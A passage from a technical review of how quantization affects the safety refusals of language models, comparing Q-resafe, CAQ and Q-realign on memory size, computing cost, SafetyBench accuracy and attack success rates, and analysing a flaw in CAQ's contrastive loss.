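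Choosing whole matrices might make it practical to protect safety. A developer could add up the safety scores in each matrix and store only the highest-scoring matrices in 8 bits. For example, FAMPWQ found two kinds of matrix especially sensitive: the value projections in the attention layers and the down-projections in the feed-forward layers. Together they make up about 29% of Llama-2-7B. Storing them in 8 bits would bring the average to 5.2 bits and the size to 4.1 GB, with 90% of the saving left. However, FAMPWQ measured sensitivity on general text, and the matrices that matter most for refusals may be different. Kaya's mixed 4/6-bit copy, with matrices chosen by position, kept its shift towards harmful answers.

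### How large is the retrained copy?

Q-resafe's retrained copies are much smaller than the protected ones on paper. Chen and colleagues list these sizes for Llama-2-7B:

| Copy | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 2.8 GB | 6.0 GB |
| QLoRA | 2.8 GB | 6.0 GB |
| LLM-QAT | 3.5 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Q-resafe | 3.5 GB | 6.5 GB |

Q-resafe did not increase the size of a model quantized with LLM-QAT, but it added 0.7 GB to one quantized with QLoRA. That was a quarter of the quantized model's size but only 7% of the memory that quantization had saved.

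The sizes don't look like careful measurements. A 2.8 GB file for Llama-2-7B is 3.6 bits per weight. AQLM can store a model at that rate, but QLoRA's format uses at least 4 bits per weight, which would take up at least 3.2 GB. The table repeats these sizes for Gemma-7B, although the original takes up 17.1 GB instead of 12.6 GB. At 4 bits per weight, Gemma should need about 4.3 GB. Chen and colleagues don't report running memory or generation speed for any of the copies.

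### Where does the update go?

The size of a retrained copy depends on what happens to the LoRA update after training. Merging the update into the original grid does not make the copy larger, but it deletes every change smaller than half a grid step.

Larger corrections survive, but rounding distorts them. Suppose the grid points are 0.02 apart, a stored weight is 0.06, and the correction from training is +0.012. The new value, 0.072, rounds to 0.08, so the weight moves by 0.02 instead.

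Storing the update separately preserves small corrections but takes extra memory. The table shows how much memory each option would need for Llama-2-7B, starting from a plain 4-bit copy of 3.2 GB. The adapters consist of a pair of LoRA matrices for each large weight matrix, at the two ranks that Chen and colleagues give.

| How the update is stored | Extra bits per weight | Total size |
|---|---|---|
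| Merged into the original 4-bit grid | 0 | 3.2 GB |
| As a second 4-bit number for every weight | 4 | 6.3 GB |
| As a 16-bit adapter, rank 128 | 0.8 | 3.7 GB |
| As a 16-bit adapter, rank 2,048 | 12.1 | 12.7 GB |

Storing a second 4-bit number for every weight makes the repaired copy as large as an 8-bit one, and adding an adapter of rank 2,048 makes it slightly larger than the unquantized model. The listed size of 3.5 GB is too small for either. It could be the size of an LLM-QAT copy with the update merged into its weights or, roughly, of a 2.8 GB QLoRA copy plus a 0.6 GB adapter of rank 128.

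The rank-128 adapter would slow the model somewhat, because the chip would have to read about 19% more bytes for each token and do two extra multiplications for each of the model's 224 large matrices. The repaired copy would still be much smaller than an 8-bit copy, and probably faster. It would differ slightly from the model that Q-resafe trained, because the training algorithm rounds the product of the two LoRA matrices and an ordinary adapter doesn't. A developer who ships the adapter should therefore run the safety test again on that version.

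Merging can also work if the program rounds to the original grid throughout training. The loss then reflects only the changes that survive rounding, and training can continue until enough weights have moved a full grid step. Q-resafe may work this way, since it rounds the update at every training step. The attack success rate fell sharply, so the update survived in whichever form Chen and colleagues tested, but it might not survive a later merge with different software.

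### A merge that loses nothing

Some updates fit into a quantized model exactly. If training changes every weight in a group by the same amount, the program can leave the stored integers alone and shift the group's zero-point instead. In the four-weight example from the first section, the scale is 0.05 and the zero-point is 6. The second weight has the stored integer 7, so its value is 0.05 × (7 − 6) = 0.05. Changing the zero-point to 5.92 gives

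$$0.05\times(7-5.92)=0.054,$$

and the other three weights also rise by exactly 0.004. The zero-point is no longer a whole number, so it needs more bits, but each group has only one. With 16 bits for every 64 weights, the cost is 0.25 bits per weight.

The drawback is that all the weights in a group have to change together. Q-resafe is supposed to change only selected weights, so it would need a different selection rule that picks whole groups. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a coarse update can restore refusals.

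### Does Q-resafe give up the gains of quantization?

Wee and colleagues write that Q-resafe is "restricted to weight-only, mixed-precision quantization" and therefore loses the efficiency that post-training quantization is meant to give. This criticism fits the version that needs no training. With 60% of the weights in 16 bits, that version keeps 32 to 40% of the memory saving, and evidence from OWQ suggests that it could run more slowly than the original model.

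The criticism fits the retrained version poorly because Q-resafe's selection there determines which weights to train, not how many bits they get. The update is meant to use the same low-bit format as the rest of the model. Rakka and colleagues consider "mixed-precision" a misnomer for a model with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, though some people use the term that way. That usage would make every ordinary AWQ copy mixed-precision too.

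"Weight-only" is more accurate, because AWQ, AQLM and QLoRA all leave the activations in 16 bits. Copies made with them can't do their arithmetic in 4 bits, with or without a repair. This restriction matters to someone who runs a busy server and wants W4A4, the setting that Wee and colleagues work in. The repair doesn't add this restriction for someone who already uses AWQ. Q-resafe isn't strictly limited to weight-only copies, since Chen and colleagues also retrained one made with LLM.int8(), which rounds activations to 8 bits.

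The reported repairs do not include one of a W4A4 copy, in which weights and activations are both rounded to 4 bits. Merging the update into the weights would suit such a copy, because the weights would stay in 4 bits and the fast arithmetic would still work. A separate 16-bit adapter would lose part of the speedup, because it would need extra multiplications in higher precision. Retraining would also have to simulate the rounding of activations, because the rounding errors change with every input.

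The loss of efficiency therefore remains unproven for the retrained version. Chen and colleagues write that they have released the models from their tests, so other researchers could check the claim. They could compare the models with plain 4-bit and 8-bit copies on one card, measuring file size, running memory and tokens per second.

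## Is it cheaper to protect safety during quantization?

Protecting safety during quantization takes less computing than repairing it afterwards, at least for one of the two main methods. Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) adds about four minutes to the quantization of a 7B model, while Q-resafe's retraining takes 1.2 GPU-hours. Q-realign takes about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card, including quantization. It is less clear whether either method prevents the loss of refusals that rounding causes, because most of the evidence for CAQ comes from multiple-choice questions and Q-realign's tests cover damage from harmful fine-tuning.

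Both methods start from the 16-bit model. A developer who has that model can also try another ordinary quantizer, which is often simpler than any of these methods.

### Choosing which rounding errors to make

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, introduced CAQ under that earlier name. It builds on the W4A4 quantizer OSTQuant, which rescales and rotates a model's numbers before rounding them. For a weight matrix *W*, inputs *X* and an invertible matrix *T*,

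$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X).$$

For example, multiplying an activation of 20 by a weight of 0.03 gives 0.6. Dividing the activation by 10 and multiplying the weight by 10 gives 2 × 0.3, which is also 0.6, but the activation is no longer an outlier. The transformation leaves the output unchanged until the program rounds the numbers, and the choice of *T* then determines which rounding errors the copy contains.

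OSTQuant chooses *T* for accuracy, while CAQ chooses it so that the quantized model predicts tokens like the safety-tuned model and unlike the pre-trained one. CAQ's approach is plausible because Kaya found that whether quantization makes a model more or less safe depends mostly on the particular errors it introduces.

CAQ measures likeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Its loss is

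$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{top}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{q}}^{\mathrm{top}}\right)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{pre}}^{\mathrm{diff}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{q}}^{\mathrm{diff}}\right).$$

The first term pulls the quantized model towards the tuned one, and covers only the 500 tokens to which the tuned model gives the highest probabilities. The second term pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained one, and covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and pre-trained models. The program rescales the probabilities within each set to add up to 1. The constant α, 0.75 by default, sets the strength of the push.

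Wee and colleagues' program presumably simulates rounding during this training, although their pseudocode rounds the model only afterwards. Without rounding, the transformed model would make exactly the same predictions as the tuned model, so the loss would never change.

The training uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B it takes about 26 minutes on one A100, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The program then merges the transformations into the weights, so the quantized model runs as fast as one made with ordinary OSTQuant and keeps the full efficiency of W4A4.

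A bigger limitation is that the method requires both the tuned and the pre-trained model. The developers of Llama and Qwen publish both, but someone who has only a tuned model can't use the method.

The choice of text also limits what the loss can target. Encyclopedia articles rarely give a model reason to refuse, so most of the differences between the two models on this text will be in style, formatting and other effects of tuning. CAQ preserves what tuning changed in general, and it helps preserve refusals only if they depend on the same features of the model.

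### Half of the lost points on SafetyBench

Wee and colleagues' main safety measure is accuracy on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | 16-bit tuned model | OSTQuant, W4A4 | CAQ, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ recovered 2.6 of the 5.1 points that OSTQuant had lost. This recovery amounts to about 300 questions, too many to be chance. The gains of 0.8 and 0.7 points on the other two models are less certain, because two models that answered independently could differ by up to about 1.3 points by chance. On Qwen2-7B, the gain was about 0.3 points.

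The result for Llama-3.1-8B also depends on α. Accuracy was 60.1% at the default setting and 58.1 to 59.0% with α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Training *T* in the same framework to match the tuned model's probabilities, with no push away from the pre-trained model, gave 58.0%. So the push added 2.1 points at the default setting and at most one point at the others. If Wee and colleagues chose the default by its SafetyBench score, 60.1% somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

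The paper says the gains are largest on questions about offensiveness and illegal activities, which safety tuning targets directly. But its figures for Llama-3.1-8B show gains over OSTQuant of 1.2 points on offensiveness, 2.8 on illegal activities and 8.4 on privacy and property. On offensiveness, the pre-trained model scored 69.4% and the tuned model 56.8%, so pushing a quantized copy away from the pre-trained model could lower its score on offensiveness questions.

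### Does a multiple-choice score measure refusal?

A model can recognise the safe option in a list and still comply with a harmful request. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the copy that kept 20% of its weights in 16 bits scored lower than the plain AWQ copy on the multiple-choice SafetyBench but complied with fewer harmful requests.

The score also depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Al Hakim and colleagues measured 76.5% for the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B, while Wee and colleagues measured 62.6%, a gap more than five times CAQ's gain.

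The clearest example of the problem is one of Wee and colleagues' failed runs, in which a version of the contrastive loss covering the whole vocabulary produced a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 69,031. A model with that perplexity predicts text little better than picking at random from its roughly 128,000 tokens, so it can't write a coherent sentence. Yet it scored 55.7% on SafetyBench, above the pre-trained model's 50.3%.

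Wee and colleagues tested refusals on one model, Qwen2-7B, using AdvBench, and report the results in a plot. CAQ had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the other quantizers. This is encouraging, but the main results for the other models don't include ASR. The main tables also leave out Q-resafe, so they don't show whether it or CAQ preserves more safety.

### Why the perplexity exploded

The full-vocabulary version of the loss has no lower limit when α is 1. In the appendix, Wee and colleagues argue that it reaches its minimum when the quantized model exactly matches the tuned one. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show that this is wrong. Suppose the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pre-trained model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Up to a constant, the loss is

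$$-0.6\log q_1+0.6\log q_2,$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quantized model's probabilities:

| First token | Second token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (same as pre-trained) | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 (same as tuned) | 0.10 | −1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −2.47 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −3.86 |

The loss keeps falling as the second token's probability approaches zero. The appendix relies on KL divergence never being negative, but this limits only the first term. The loss subtracts the second term, which can grow indefinitely.

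Training therefore has no natural stopping point. In the example, the loss depends only on the difference between the two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and it falls at a constant rate as that difference grows. This is a likely cause of the exploding perplexity at α = 1. Wee and colleagues instead attribute it to small gradients from the many improbable tokens, which could have made the problem worse.

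A smaller α weakens the pressure, but the loss can still fall without limit if the tuned model gives any token less than α times its probability under the pre-trained model. In the example, this happens whenever α is above 1/7. The perplexity of the full-vocabulary version was 8.42 at α = 0.2, 8.86 at 0.5 and 10.68 at 0.75, before the jump to 69,031.

CAQ's restriction to 500 tokens per term doesn't remove the flaw either, because with only two tokens, each set would contain both. The restriction did keep training stable in practice, with a perplexity of 8.43 at α = 1. But Wee and colleagues report that test only for Llama-3.1-8B, so developers who use CAQ on other models should watch for the same failure.

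### Q-realign: separating harmful from harmless prompts

Tan and colleagues published Q-realign in January 2026 for models that fine-tuning has made less likely to refuse harmful prompts. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations in a safety-tuned model, and that fine-tuning moves the two groups closer together. When they generated answers directly from the middle and upper layers of the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts from about layer 20 onwards. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful examples, it refused fewer than 20% of harmful prompts even at layer 30.

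Q-realign tries to restore the separation while it quantizes the model. For each layer, the program first trains a probe, a simple classifier that calculates a score

$$s=w^\top h+b$$

from the layer's activations *h*, averaged over the prompt's tokens. A positive score means that the prompt looks harmful. Tan and colleagues trained the probes on the safety-tuned model with 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, holding back a fifth of them for testing. The probes were more than 90% accurate in every layer. Training them takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and a developer can reuse them for other models fine-tuned from the same original.

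The program then goes through the fine-tuned model layer by layer and learns how to scale its numbers and where to clip its weights before rounding. For harmless prompts, it minimises the usual reconstruction error, which preserves ordinary abilities. For harmful prompts, it minimises log(1 + e^(−*s*)), multiplied by a constant. Before that multiplication, the loss is 1.31 for a score of −1 and 0.13 for a score of 2, so training moves the activations of harmful prompts to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. The model should then treat these prompts as harmful and refuse them.

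Q-realign's large effect on behaviour probably comes mostly from clipping, which limits the largest weights. Scaling leaves the unrounded output unchanged, and rounding errors are small at 8 bits, the default here. If the program clipped the four-weight example at 0.30, the weight 0.45 would become 0.30, a far larger change than rounding makes. Q-realign is closer to a repair than its name suggests, because it edits the weights through the quantizer's settings.

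### What did Q-realign restore?

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca instructions, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench requests and the accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Model | ASR after fine-tuning | Best other defence | Q-realign | MMLU, before and after Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.23% | 15.00% | 8.65% | 48.30 / 47.77% |
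| Gemma-2-9B | 67.11% | 9.81% | 4.02% | 68.78 / 66.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.38% | 11.73% | 5.78% | 74.29 / 72.79% |

These are large improvements for a loss of 0.5 to 2.3 points in accuracy. The harmful prompts used in quantization came from another dataset, BeaverTails, so the method didn't simply learn the test requests. On a Llama-2 model fine-tuned only on harmless data, Q-realign lowered the ASR from 3.07% to 0.77%.

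Fewer bits weaken the result. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-2's ASR was 13.63% and its MMLU accuracy was 45.36%. When activations were also reduced to 4 bits (W4A4), the ASR fell to 2.88%, but only because the model had broken down. Its accuracy was 28.36%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among MMLU's four options. Tan and colleagues recognise that the low ASR is meaningless in this case, and suggest combining their method with a better W4A4 quantizer.

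Q-realign needs prompts labelled harmful or harmless, but it doesn't need safe answers to learn from. Besides the probe's 1,000 prompts, quantization uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless ones. When Tan and colleagues used equal numbers of each, the ASR rose from 8.65% to 15.77%. When they used only harmful prompts, the output became incoherent because nothing in the loss preserved ordinary answers.

The tests don't measure whether the models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. This matters especially because the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, which contains mostly everyday instructions, so a probe trained on them may learn to treat any mention of weapons or drugs as harmful. The tests also don't include a model that lost its refusals through rounding alone.

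### Comparing the costs

The table compares what each method requires for a model of about 7 billion weights:

| | CAQ | Q-realign | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 26 minutes on an A100, 4 more than OSTQuant | 1.4 hours on an A6000 or about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090 | 1.2 GPU-hours on A100s, after quantization |
| Data | 128 samples of Wikipedia text | 1,200 prompts labelled harmful or harmless | Prompts, with answers from the original and the copy |
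| Models | Tuned and pre-trained, 16-bit | Fine-tuned, plus its safety-tuned original for the probes, 16-bit | Quantized copy, plus answers from the original |
| Main format tested | W4A4 | 8-bit weights and activations | 4- and 8-bit weights |

CAQ adds four minutes for a developer who already plans to use OSTQuant. Someone who already has a faulty copy needs the full 26 minutes, which is still less than half of Q-resafe's time. Q-realign saves little or no time over Q-resafe, depending on the card, but its time includes the quantization.

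Q-realign has a clearer advantage in memory use. It loads and optimises one layer at a time, so it needs 7.0 GB for a 7B model. Tan and colleagues report that a single RTX 4090 can handle models with up to 30 billion weights this way. Q-resafe has to run the whole original 16-bit model, which is 12.6 GB for Llama-2-7B, to collect that model's answers. A GPU with little memory may therefore be able to quantize a model again with Q-realign but not generate the data Q-resafe needs for a repair.

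The differences in time are minor for most developers, because an hour or two on one card costs little. All three methods also require testing the finished copy and checking whether it refuses too much, which could take longer than any of the methods themselves.

### Protection before quantization

During safety tuning, the original developer could also make refusals robust to rounding. *Quantization Undoes Alignment (2026)*, a study of stereotypes, found that at 3 bits, models gave stereotyped answers to 6 to 21% of the questions on which they had previously shown no bias. It suggests simulating rounding errors during safety tuning. It also mentions a short round of safety tuning after quantization, using a small set of ambiguous prompts, but leaves both ideas for later work.

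Chen and colleagues likewise end their paper on Q-resafe by calling quantization-aware training (QAT) designed for safety a promising alternative to patching. This training would cost much more than CAQ, but one developer could pay for it once and every user who quantized the model would benefit. Ordinary QAT isn't enough, because it tends to weaken safety, as Al Hakim and colleagues conclude from earlier studies. They find mixed results for post-training quantization.

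### Quantizing again with another quantizer

A developer who has the 16-bit model can also replace a faulty copy with one made by another ordinary quantizer. In Wee and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B at W4A4, the choice of quantizer mattered much more than CAQ's contrastive loss. Switching from GPTQ to OSTQuant raised SafetyBench accuracy by 20.9 points, from 36.6% to 57.5%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it another 2.6 points. Accuracy with QuaRot was 54.8%.

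After testing the safety of weight-only copies directly and checking the judge's labels, Kadadekar rejected four of the five AWQ copies and five of the six GPTQ copies, but only one of six in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format and none of six in its slightly larger Q5_K_M format. Likewise, Kaya's Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant rise in harmful answers, unlike the default 4-bit copy, so changing the file format would have solved the problem without any training.

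Sometimes changing a setting of the quantizer is enough to protect safety. Xu and colleagues tried giving each channel its own scale when they quantized the key–value cache. This prevented nearly all of the loss of refusals in models where the activations that matter for safety are in different channels from the outliers, but it didn't help in models where the two share channels. Xu and colleagues could tell the two kinds of model apart with 20 prompts. They also found a case in which rotating the numbers before rounding made safety worse, so a more elaborate quantizer isn't necessarily safer.

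Each new copy needs its own safety test. If a developer makes five copies and keeps the one with the lowest ASR, that low score is probably partly luck. Testing the chosen copy again, on prompts that weren't used to choose it, gives a fairer estimate of its ASR.

### When repair still makes sense

Q-resafe takes the original model as an input. Anyone who has downloaded the original weights to run Q-resafe can instead quantize them again, which is normally worth trying first.

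Repair makes more sense for someone who has only a quantized copy. Q-resafe needs the original model's answers, which a developer could collect through an online service. It doesn't need the original's weights, whereas CAQ, Q-realign and ordinary quantizers do. If the original isn't available as a service either, the developer needs another model to supply the answers and can't test the repaired copy against the original's behaviour.

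A developer may also have no choice of quantizer, because the phone or server runs only one low-bit format or the company has approved only one. Even then, a developer with the original model can try other calibration texts or group sizes, which change the rounding errors without changing the format. Repair becomes the better option if every permitted copy fails the safety test. This is most likely at 2 or 3 bits, where rounding does serious damage and the device may have no room for more bits.

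A third case is a copy that someone fine-tuned after quantization. Quantizing the original again would discard the fine-tuning. The developer could attach the trained LoRA adapter to a new copy, but the adapter was trained with the old copy's rounding errors and may work less well with different ones. Repairing the existing copy avoids that problem, provided that training on the preference pairs doesn't harm performance on the new task.
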